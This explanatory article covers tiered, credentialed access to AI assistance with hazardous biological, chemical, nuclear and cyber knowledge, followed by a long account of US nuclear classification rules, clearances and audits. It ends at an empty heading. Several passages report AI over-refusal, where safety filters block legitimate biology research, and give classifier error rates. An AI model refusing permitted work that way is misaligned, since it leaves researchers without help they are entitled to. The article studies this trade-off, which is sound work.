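# Tiered and credentialed access to hazardous-knowledge assistance from AI systems

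## Hazardous knowledge and the idea of tiered access

Under tiered access, an AI company gives some groups of users more help than others. The debate about it concerns hazardous knowledge, meaning information or practical guidance that could materially help someone build or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. The leading AI companies make their models refuse requests for such knowledge or answer them only in general terms. Some of the people they turn away are vaccine researchers, network security teams, arms-control analysts and officials with security clearances. Supporters of tiered access hold that these people, once a company has verified them, should get answers that unverified users do not.

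In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack could ask it in exactly the same words, so the model cannot tell them apart from the text. The researcher could mention the vaccine project, but the attacker could claim the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Claude "typically cannot verify" what people tell it about themselves.

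Anthropic advises Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best across all of them, so that each answer is something like a policy. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the help to hurt others. Anthropic puts real help towards weapons that could kill large numbers of people in this category, and wants Claude to withhold it even from a user who is probably doing vaccine research. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because they can do little damage with the answer or because everyone else gains a lot from it. The best reply depends on who the senders are. Tiered access tries to narrow them to people whose employers and training a company has checked, which might reduce the share of attackers enough to change the best reply.

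### Dual-use knowledge, uplift and safety filters

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves protective or scientific work and can also cause harm. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the company restricts biology on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models.

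The usual measure of how much dual-use knowledge matters is uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources allow. A fact that appears in every textbook gives almost no uplift. For this reason, the safeguards in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) did not aim to stop a model from giving out single, commonly available facts. Experts had told the company that most of the danger lay in repeated assistance with long, failure-prone work. Uplift also depends on the person, since an explanation that greatly helps a beginner may add nothing to what a specialist already knows.

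A safety filter, which the companies call a classifier, automatically detects risky requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. It is usually a separate AI model that runs alongside the main one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-step filter for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. A fast model first picks out anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then decides which category of biological content the answer belongs to, which determines whether the user may see it.

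Such filters make mistakes, and their developers choose which kind is more common. OpenAI tuned this one to catch as much dangerous material as possible, even though that meant blocking some safe material. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 35% of what it flagged was permissible biology. These figures show how hard the boundary is to draw, but they don't measure how often ordinary users are refused, because everyday traffic contains far fewer borderline cases. Refusing a request that was legitimate and safe to answer is an over-refusal. Wybitul calls the opposite error, answering a request that should have been refused, an under-refusal.

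Better filters reduce over-refusal only up to a point. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then retrained the filter and in August 2026 reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions in its tests. The improvement was mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. The filter still covered requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. When a researcher and an attacker send the same text, even a more precise filter can't tell them apart, so any additional evidence has to come from outside the conversation. A credential is evidence of this kind that unlocks a tier, such as a verified identity, an employer, a certification or a clearance.

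### Identity, qualification and intent

Different credentials establish different things. An identity check establishes who a user is, but not whether they know how to work safely with a dangerous pathogen. Its main use is to deter abuse and leave a trail for investigators. The commercial services that Wybitul looked at cost under $2 per person.

Evidence of qualification, such as a university post, a professional certificate or a government permit to handle high-risk organisms, shows that someone has training and a plausible reason to ask, but also that they could act on the answer. OpenAI built its safeguards for ChatGPT agent around the dangers that the model might help novices create known biological threats and might help experts create, modify and deploy them. Experts who mean harm are rarer than curious beginners but more capable, and a check on qualifications admits them along with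 honest experts.

Companies would most like to know a user's intent, but no document certifies it. They estimate it by asking applicants what they plan to do, as on the form for OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and by monitoring how people use the model once they have access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company shut down, concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It adds that openly malicious actors tend to be the less sophisticated ones. It also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a scientist could have given a true name, held a real qualification and described an innocent purpose in good faith, and still have advanced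 a weapons programme.

Anthropic nonetheless concluded that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. These programmes use facts about the account and the institution behind it as a proxy for the user's intent, which a filter cannot detect. The proxy may or may not be reliable, and the Biopreparat example is a reason for caution about institutions in particular.

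### What can differ between users

Once a company has sorted its users, it can treat them differently in several ways:

- It can lift a refusal. In 2025 Anthropic allowed vetted organisations exemptions from certain actions of its safety filter, and kept the right to switch the filter back on if it saw misuse.
- It can change the level of detail. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a default for the general public of high-level explanation without actionable steps, alongside plans to give vetted institutions the most helpful models.
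- It can change which model replies. When the filter on Fable 5 intervenes, a weaker model usually takes over. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.
- It can restrict tools. Some specialised biological software already sits behind licences or trusted-user programmes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum, an industry body, warns that general AI systems may become able to approximate what those tools do.
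- It can open a different model altogether, as OpenAI does with the system in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), which only eligible organisations may use. Or it can offer the same model with fewer safeguards: Claude Mythos 5 is, by Anthropic's description, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

A higher tier can still have limits. OpenAI divides sensitive biology into assistance with weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk dual-use work, which includes much vaccine and drug research; and low-risk dual-use material, such as general scientific explanation. Most of the argument over tiers is about high-risk dual-use work. Under the access programme OpenAI planned for ChatGPT agent, accepted users would get detailed answers in that category, but assistance with weaponisation would stay blocked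 for everyone.

### Defenders, analysts and cleared personnel

Defenders are people who build protections: vaccine and drug researchers, biodefence developers, and security teams who look for software flaws before attackers do. They need practical help, often with the same procedures an attacker would want, and companies have sought them out first. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that OpenAI was sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and offering early access to US federal agencies.

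Analysts study weapons without making them. They include arms-control specialists who judge whether a state is keeping to a treaty, and researchers who follow weapons programmes through public sources. They often have weaker credentials than a laboratory, and their work can look like espionage. Anthropic banned a China-based user, a self-described defence intelligence writer leading a team of three. The user collected public information about directed-energy weapons and their suppliers, using many of the same databases an arms-control analyst might consult, and drafted briefings for restricted circulation. Anthropic assessed that the purpose included reverse-engineering a weapon.

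Cleared personnel are officials and contractors who hold a clearance, which means a government has already vetted them and found that they may be trusted with classified information. A clearance is evidence that a person is trustworthy, but it does not show that they need a particular answer. Governments themselves let cleared people see only what their current task requires.

Cybersecurity belongs in this discussion alongside biological, chemical and nuclear weapons because its access programmes are the most developed. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Security professionals could already apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards on its Opus models, when Anthropic had only promised details of how biologists could get access to its strongest models. The gap between cybersecurity and biology has since narrowed.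 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, and Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### From structured access to the safeguards of 2025

The idea of tiered access is older than these products. In the early 2020s, AI developers mostly debated which models and code to publish. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that they instead ask how people should be able to use the technology. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users work with it remotely. "Use controls" govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. A second set of controls stops users from modifying or copying the model to get around the use controls. In one of Shevlane's examples, which resembles a modern tier, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses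 can leave medicine in the training data and turn away users who want it for diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available only to approved users, was an early case of structured access.

Shevlane's argument rests on a distinction between facts and practical know-how. A government can tell some people how many warheads it has and withhold the number from others. Know-how is harder to share selectively, because it has many applications, good and bad, and anyone who has enough for the good ones can also pursue the bad ones. The owner also cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. Shevlane concluded that developers should let people use a model without giving them the model itself. The same reasoning raises a problem for hazardous knowledge, because a detailed answer from a model is itself practical know-how. Closing a user's account does not take back the answers the user has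 already copied.

Tiered access to biology assistance became a practical matter in 2025, when two companies switched on much stronger safeguards. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. It applied the protections because the model's test results were clearly higher than its predecessor's, it could not rule out that they were needed, and it wanted to refine them before they became necessary. The new filters covered only biological weapons at first, and the design included exemptions for vetted organisations from the start.

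OpenAI took the same step in July with ChatGPT agent. Its threshold was similar: whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but had activated the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Both companies knowingly burdened legitimate users to protect against a danger that neither had demonstrated.

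Evidence of the danger has since grown. Anthropic's assessments in 2026 found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw less-skilled actors and states as the main threat. As models become more capable, scientists also lose more useful help when their requests are refused, and people disagree about what to do.

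Wybitul and the companies that run access programmes would give verified users more help. Others would have models give everyone the same answers and withhold the most dangerous material, even from people who probably deserve it. Still others think governments, which already decide who may see nuclear secrets, should also control access to this knowledge.

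## How nuclear classification defines secrets and grants access

The United States has controlled nuclear information by statute since 1946, under a separate system from the one that covers its other secrets. Officials must decide which knowledge to restrict and who may have it, as must an AI company that offers tiered access. The central category, Restricted Data, covers information about nuclear weapons, the materials they use and nuclear energy. This information is secret by definition unless the government declassifies it.

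Congress defined Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept the category when it replaced that law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy administers the category under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), usually called Part 1045. An internal order, the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), sets out the duties of the department's own staff and contractors. Below these rules are classification guides, which list topics and give the classification level, if any, of each. Most of the people who mark nuclear documents work only from the guides and have no power to decide what should be secret.

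### The first declassification rules

Scientists restricted nuclear information before the government did. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on nuclear fission, according to Quist (2002), in *Security Classification of Information*, a history written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The effort failed at first, but by June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates, so the scientists who wrote them would still get credit. One of these papers showed that a particular material would work well in reactors. German scientists mismeasured the relevant property of that material and turned to another, which they never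 obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

Inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, all atomic-energy information was secret from the start. Officials gave little thought to the principles of secrecy until they wanted to publish something. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, planned a public account of it, known as the Smyth Report, and had two scientists, Richard Tolman and Henry Smyth, write rules for what it could contain. As Quist describes these rules, an item had to meet at least one requirement in each of three groups:

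- It was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

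The 15-scientist test is an early measure of what AI companies now call uplift, since it is based on how many people and how much time someone would need to do without the secret. The report omitted all information about the actual construction of a bomb.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general declassification policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, doubted that concealing science could make the country safer in the long run. They thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would badly weaken the United States in perhaps twenty. They listed eight reasons to release information, including scientific progress and how easily others could obtain the same result, and three to withhold it: harm to military security, to the US position in international discussions, and to patents.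 They considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided against it.

The committee also sorted the project's topics into those to declassify at once, those to consider declassifying and those to keep secret. President Truman approved the policy, which became a declassification guide dated 30 March 1946. The guide was itself classified. The committee had warned that a complete list of topics gave an overall picture of the project, so officials produced six guides and gave each reviewer only those they needed.

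Reviewers soon found information that the guide did not mention. The Army refused to publish anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists objected that the guide was meant to give broad direction and leave the details to expert reviewers, and the Army gave way. Reviewers had processed about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Today's rules are closer to the Army's original position, because the officials who apply the guides may not decide cases the guides do not cover.

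### Restricted Data and "born secret"

The first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, but Congress found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control, and the final Act covered nearly everything. It defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to produce power. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release only data that it judged would not "adversely affect the common defense and security". One of the commission's early directors of classification found it hard to conclude this about any technical fact.

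The 1954 Act kept much the same definition but had a different purpose. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) explains that Congress now wanted US industry to build nuclear power stations, and companies needed more information to do so. The current definition covers the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The department may now declassify information if publishing it would not cause "undue risk", so some risk is allowed.

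Restricted Data is often called "born secret" or "born classified". Information that meets the definition is in the category from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has seen it, whereas other government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Quist explains that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it needs control immediately. In Quist's account, the government can remove information from the category but cannot decide to put it there, because the Act's definition already puts it there.

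Restricted Data can also come from a private inventor who has no government contract, clearance or access to secret documents. Under Part 1045, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such private information. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though it need not reveal any details. For example, according to an archived Department of Energy page, staff evaluate private technologies that show potential for enriching uranium to see whether the Secretary needs to rule on them. In 1979 the government invoked the Act against a magazine, *The Progressive*. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), from the House Committee on Government Operations, examined such powers.

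Current regulations make "born secret" work more like a presumption. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director may keep it classified only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security, and must let it go if there is significant doubt. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the director has to consider whether:

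- knowledgeable people already know the information so widely that classifying it would make the system less credible;
- publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise put US weapons at risk;
- it would significantly help an adversary, or help terrorists, to acquire nuclear weapons or materials;
- it would harm foreign relations;
- it would benefit public debate, education or economic growth;
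- it would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

Part 1045 also contains presumptions about broad areas of information, which the director uses as a starting point. Basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are generally unclassified. Detailed weapon designs, even for retired weapons, and the details of critical production steps are generally Restricted Data. OpenAI planned a similar boundary between general explanation and usable detail for public users of its models in biology. Officials may depart from a presumption, but they must justify doing so. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, or to withhold information that bears solely on health, safety or the physical environment.

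### How other categories differ

Most government secrets outside the nuclear field are National Security Information, which presidents regulate by executive order. Under the current order, Executive Order 13526, information can be classified only if an authorised official decides that its disclosure could damage national security, and if it belongs to the government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control. *Classified National Security Information* (2009), a White House draft of the order, already included the second condition. A private person's independent idea therefore falls outside the order, although it can be Restricted Data.

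Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The category holds information about the military use of nuclear weapons, which the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed from the Restricted Data category. The armed forces needed it once they held large numbers of weapons and had to train people to handle and guard them. Within the United States, this information can have the same protection as National Security Information, but the stricter Restricted Data rules still apply to sharing it with other countries. A similar category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, lets intelligence agencies work with information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

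Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information mainly concerns the design and security of nuclear facilities. It is not classified, but people may not circulate it freely. A category like this can easily grow. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), the department rewrote its rules partly to stop officials from applying the category too broadly.

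| Category | Who decides | Can it cover purely private work? | When does classification end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Congress, by definition; the Energy Department rules on new information | Yes | Only when the Energy Department acts |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense Departments jointly | Only if it was Restricted Data first | Only when both departments act |
| National Security Information | Officials with authority under the executive order | No | On a set date or event, unless exempt |
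| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Trained reviewing officials | Depends on the Energy Department's rules | It is never classified |

All three classified categories in the table use the same levels, which reflect how much harm disclosure would do. The category determines whose rules apply. Part 1045 and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Order 13526* (2010) both use Top Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret for "serious damage". They differ only on Confidential, the lowest level, for which the executive order requires damage to national security and the nuclear rules require undue risk to the common defence and security.

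### What a classification guide contains

Few employees could apply terms like "undue risk" consistently to a technical report, so a classification guide settles many of these judgments in advance. It divides a subject into specific topics and lists each one as unclassified or as classified at a stated level and category. Some topics carry conditions; for example, a fact may be unclassified alone but classified when it appears with another fact. Guides for National Security Information also state how long the information stays classified.

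The Office of Classification issues the main nuclear guides, some of them jointly with the Defense Department or other agencies. A classification officer at a laboratory can draft a more detailed guide for local work, but the office has to approve it. Officials must review every guide in full at least once every five years. The Defense Department's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999), a handbook for people who write guides, recommends that they start with existing guidance and the state of the art, then identify what advantage the information gives, and only later pick out the specific items that need classification. The Federation of American Scientists reported that agencies across the government were using more than two thousand guides around the time President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009.

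The department limits its classification guides to people who need them for their work, even when the topics inside are not classified. Many guides are classified because a precise description of a secret can reveal it. *Weapons Classification Guide* (Greenewald, 2015) reproduces a 63-page guide from 1960 that the government took about eight years to release, with much of the text still withheld.

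An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a small country treats the recipe for its national honey cake as a secret. It has a Cake Office that follows the nuclear rules, and the office's guide, CG-CAKE-1, contains these topics:

| Topic | Information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | The cake contains flour, eggs and honey | Unclassified |
| 102 | The cake contains orange peel | Secret |
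| 103 | The amount of honey in one cake | Confidential |
| 104 | The amount of honey delivered to the bakery | Unclassified, but Confidential together with the number of cakes baked |
| 105 | The name of the honey supplier | Unclassified |

Anyone who reads topic 102 learns about the orange peel, so the whole guide has to be Secret. The office could give the delivery staff an extract containing only topics 104 and 105, much as the Manhattan Project split its guide among reviewers.

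### From draft to declassified document

In the nuclear system, authors can't decide for themselves whether a document is secret. The contractor UCOR reminds its staff in *All Materials Within a Classified Subject Area Must Be Reviewed* that a document in a subject area with a classification guide needs a review even if it turns out to be unclassified. Until the review, the author marks the draft as a working paper and protects it at the highest classification level it might contain. The review must take place before the document leaves the group that produced it or goes into permanent files, and no later than 180 days after the last change.

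The report goes to Tomas, the bakery's derivative classifier. A derivative classifier uses an existing guide, or sometimes an already marked document, to decide how a new document must be marked. Tomas compares the report with the guide and finds topic 104. He does not judge whether the honey cake should be secret. The two figures are harmless separately but Confidential together, because anyone can divide 40 kilograms of honey by 200 cakes and learn that each cake contains 200 grams. Under the nuclear rules, this is classification by association. Classification by compilation is similar but applies to large collections of unclassified items, which can become classified because of how someone has selected or arranged them.

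At Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the people who do this job are nearly always senior staff with expertise in a relevant science or engineering field. Each must complete training, pass a test and receive a written appointment limited to particular subjects, then take another test every two years. Sinkula advises them to consider what a reader could infer from a document as well as what is written in it. They may raise a document's classification but not lower or remove it. If they make an honest mistake while following a reasonable reading of the guide, the department may not punish them. Negligent or deliberate misclassification, including marking a document too high, can bring penalties.

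Tomas marks the report Confidential and adds his name, his position, and the title and date of the guide, so anyone who doubts the decision can trace it to a person and a written rule. A real document containing Restricted Data also carries a warning about criminal penalties and never has an automatic declassification date. Ines could instead delete the number of cakes, leaving only unclassified facts. Tomas's approval would still not be enough for her to print the report in a magazine. Nuclear documents intended for the public or for testimony to Congress need a further review by a classification officer or someone with specific authority to release them.

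The Department of Energy has a separate rule for computer output. Printed output from a classified computer system normally needs a review, unless it is already a properly marked final document or working paper. The department can exempt a program's output from this review if staff have verified that the output is consistent and a classification officer has determined that it always has the same classification. A program that fills in fixed fields could qualify, but a language model would have trouble doing so because it writes a different answer to each question, so someone would have to review its answers one by one.

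#### When the guide has no answer

Later the bakery buys a machine that measures the sweetness of every slice, and Ines puts a chart of the readings in her next report. The guide contains nothing about sweetness. The chart does not state the amount of honey, but an expert might be able to estimate it from the readings. Tomas could mark the report Confidential if topic 103 could reasonably be read to cover the readings, but he decides that it can't. Part 1045 does not allow him to invent a rule, so he asks the official who manages the programme whether any other guidance applies.

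If there is none, the case goes to the director of the Office of Classification. In the nuclear system, the director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director weighs the criteria for new Restricted Data and must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the document. Until then, staff must protect the document as at least Secret. Ines's chart would therefore be protected more strictly than the amount of honey, which is only Confidential. The delay can hinder researchers, but it prevents a local official from releasing information whose importance nobody has considered. Where appropriate, the decision becomes a new topic in the guide, so that the next classifier can settle the same question at once.

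#### Challenges and declassification

Ines thinks the sweetness readings are harmless and challenges the decision. Under the nuclear rules, employees are encouraged and expected to do this, and retaliation is forbidden. She can start with Tomas or write directly to the Office of Classification. The agency must respond within 60 days. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, or none comes within 180 days, she can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification and then to a more senior official in the Energy Department. For National Security Information, a panel drawn from several agencies can hear a further appeal. The panel has no authority over Restricted Data, so the Energy Department, which controls that information, also makes the final decision on it.

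The Cake Office eventually decides that the amount of honey no longer needs protection and changes topic 103. This declassifies the information, but the old reports that mention it stay classified until someone reviews each one. For most nuclear documents, two people who know the subject must do the review, and the second must have specific authority to declassify. They cross out the old markings but leave them legible. Members of the public can also propose that the Energy Department declassify something, and any government agency that receives a request for a document containing Restricted Data has to send it to the department.

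A leak does not declassify information either. If a newspaper prints the amount of honey while it is still Confidential, Tomas may not confirm or deny it. People with access to nuclear secrets follow the same "no comment" policy, because their reaction could show outsiders which published claims are accurate. If a leak is credible enough, though, the department considers whether to declassify the information.

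### Clearances, need to know and compartments

To read a document marked as Restricted Data, a person first needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The Energy Department's two main kinds are Q and L. A Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance involves a less extensive investigation and gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, although it also covers Formerly Restricted Data and National Security Information up to Secret. The derivative classifiers at Los Alamos all hold Q clearances. Before seeing any Restricted Data, employees must also learn how to recognise it, who may review it and how to challenge its classification.

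Cleared people may still see only what their current task requires, a rule known as need to know. A physicist with a Q clearance who works on one weapon component may not read about another out of curiosity. Access to Restricted Data therefore depends on separate judgements about the person and the task. Most AI access programmes rely more on the judgement about the person. They may ask what a user intends to do, but once accepted, the user can often ask about a whole field.

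Civilian scientists adopted the need-to-know rule before General Groves, with whom it is usually associated. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which recruited academic scientists for military research, decided to give each person only the classified information needed for their own tasks. It wanted to reassure the armed forces, which doubted that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary, whom Quist quotes, later concluded that such strict separation had been unnecessary, but thought it had very probably made the armed forces more willing to share their own secrets at the start.

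Groves then applied the principle throughout the Manhattan Project. People could have only the information their jobs required, and laboratories had to negotiate formal arrangements before exchanging results. Few people, even at the highest levels of government, knew the project's purpose before Hiroshima. But the restrictions also delayed the work at least once and, by one account that Quist cites, almost led to a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because they kept safety information from people who needed it.

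The department keeps the most sensitive weapons data in compartments called Sigma categories, which admit only some of the people who already have the right clearance. Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 cover the systems that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon and the ways those systems might fail. The Department of Energy (2010) limited both to people with a verified need to know the information to do their jobs safely and effectively. The Defense Department has its own restricted category for critical weapon design information, and further markings apply to atomic information from Britain.

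## Problems in defining and marking nuclear secrets

Clearances and compartments protect only what officials have decided to classify. Since the end of the Cold War, several official reviews have concluded that the Energy Department classifies too much. Inspectors have also found material that should have been classified but wasn't, including nuclear weapons information in an unclassified document in a laboratory library. Some cases are hard even when everyone follows the rules. Harmless facts can become sensitive when combined, newspapers print secrets, and people outside the government sometimes work them out independently.

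### Over-classification

In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, announced an Openness Initiative to release more of the department's Cold War information. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the classification system while the department was rethinking it. *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) quoted an earlier study, based on interviews across the department, that found an "almost universal belief" that there was too much material to protect, some of it unnecessarily classified and some classified too highly. These opinions came from people inside the system, though they can't show how many documents were wrongly marked.

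The committee thought the department's incentives favoured over-classification. An official who releases something dangerous can't take it back, while unnecessary secrecy mostly harms other people. The department put the direct cost of its classification system at nearly $100 million a year. The National Research Council thought the indirect costs, in lost productivity and public accountability, were probably several times larger. The department estimated that it held 280 million classified pages, a figure the committee considered very uncertain. Reviewing them all by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years, and staff were creating new classified documents faster than they released old ones. The committee suggested artificial intelligence might eventually help.

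Classification also restricted access to information that was not meant to be secret. The department had decided that everything about the environmental, safety and health effects of its work was unclassified in principle. But the public could not see much of it because it was in documents that also contained secrets, and someone had to review each document before release.

During the Cold War, officials worried less about old weapon designs because the Soviet Union already had better ones. By 1995 they worried more about countries and terrorist groups with less technical skill, which might find older, simpler designs more useful. The committee accepted this as a reason for caution about design and production information. It was less convinced that the argument applied to the size of nuclear stockpiles and most past weapons activities, which had mattered chiefly to Soviet war planners.

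### Two audits with very different error rates

In June 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reports titled *Managing Sensitive Information*, one on the Energy Department and one on the Defense Department. The auditors reported that 0.16% of the Energy documents were misclassified, and they questioned the classification of 26% of the Defense documents.

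| | Energy Department | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12,170 documents from 34 inspections, 2000–2005 | 111 documents from five offices, 2003–2005 |
| Who judged the documents | The department's own inspectors | GAO analysts |
| Classification problems | 20 documents misclassified (0.16%) | 29 documents questioned (26%) |
| Marking errors | Not in the count | 92 or 93 documents (GAO gives both figures) |

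Much of the gap comes from how the two reviews worked. The Energy Department's inspectors checked whether each site followed the department's own policies. GAO did not recheck their judgements, because it had no access to the necessary nuclear expertise outside the department. A document classified according to an overcautious guide would presumably count as correct. The low error rate is therefore compatible with the National Academies' finding that the department classified too much.

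At Los Alamos the inspectors could enter any vault or library and pull files from the shelves, but at an office in Albuquerque they chose from documents that local officials had picked out. The department had no complete inventory of its classified documents, so nobody could have drawn a strictly random sample.

At the Defense Department, two GAO analysts separately reviewed each document using a 16-item checklist. They asked whether the information met the criteria for classification and whether the author had treated similar information consistently. They questioned 29 documents, but not all of these were confirmed as errors. Three of the five offices replied, covering 17 documents. In 13 of these, GAO had doubted that all the information marked as classified needed to be. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential,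 and they gave no opinion on three. The sample came only from offices serving the Secretary of Defense, and GAO warned against applying the results to the whole department.

Documents that contain only National Security Information need a classification level for each paragraph and declassification instructions, but nuclear documents need neither. About three quarters of the Energy Department's classification decisions in 2005 concerned nuclear categories, so Defense Department staff had more opportunities to make marking mistakes than Energy Department staff. The Defense Department's most common marking errors involved declassification instructions, missing sources and paragraph markings.

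Even so, the Energy Department probably managed classification better. It had about 4,600 derivative classifiers, whom it trained and recertified every three years, and they could classify nuclear documents only from a guide. At the Defense Department, more than 1.8 million people with clearances were potential derivative classifiers. Of the 19 Defense organisations GAO reviewed, eight left basic principles out of their training, 14 did not test what staff had learned, and 11 did not carry out the required self-inspections. In 2004 a former senior Defense official, estimating from experience, had told Congress that half of the department's information might be over-classified, counting items marked at too high a level.

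Most of the Energy Department's 20 errors were documents classified at the wrong level or in the wrong category. GAO was more concerned about the few that should have been classified and were not, like the one in the Los Alamos library. At Sandia, another weapons laboratory, inspectors found classified information in two of more than 170 unclassified documents. Without an inspection, these errors would probably have gone unnoticed, and the department had stopped inspecting from October 2005 until February 2006 while it moved the work to another office. It accepted GAO's recommendations, which included more random sampling, but said its oversight had remained effective. The Defense Department accepted all six recommendations in GAO's report on it.

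The US government does not know how many classified documents it has. Agencies estimate how many classification decisions they make each year, and their methods can greatly change the result. The National Security Agency reported 12.5 million decisions for 2002 and seven decisions for 2003 because it counted emails in the first year but not the second.

### Outdated and conflicting guides

A derivative classifier who follows an old guide will repeat its mistakes in every new document. Navy and Air Force officials showed GAO some guides that had not received their five-yearly reviews. Two of the 19 Defense organisations could not tell the auditors how many guides they were responsible for. The others estimated a combined total of more than 2,200, while the department's central library held about 1,400. The library's staff could not list which guides they had or which were missing, and they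 could not make officials send updates.

The Defense Department objected that GAO had been unfair to the Navy, which had a central collection of guides and, according to the department, tracked which ones were current. GAO added the collection to its report but saw no evidence of systematic tracking. The Navy later introduced a system for finding differences between its guides, according to the National Coalition for History. It did so during a government-wide guide review that President Obama ordered in 2009 and agencies had to finish by July 2012. The next review was due in 2017.

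The Energy Department had fewer problems of this kind. It used more than 300 guides, and its Office of Classification oversaw regular updates. In 2005 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, called the department's extensive use of guides a best practice. A central office can keep guides consistent, but it can also apply an overcautious decision everywhere.

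Agencies don't agree on what their markings mean. GAO found that one agency marked records "D" to deny automatic declassification and "R" to release them, while another used "D" for declassify and "R" for retain. National Archives officials told GAO that the lack of a common standard had contributed to the accidental release of classified information.

### Classification by compilation

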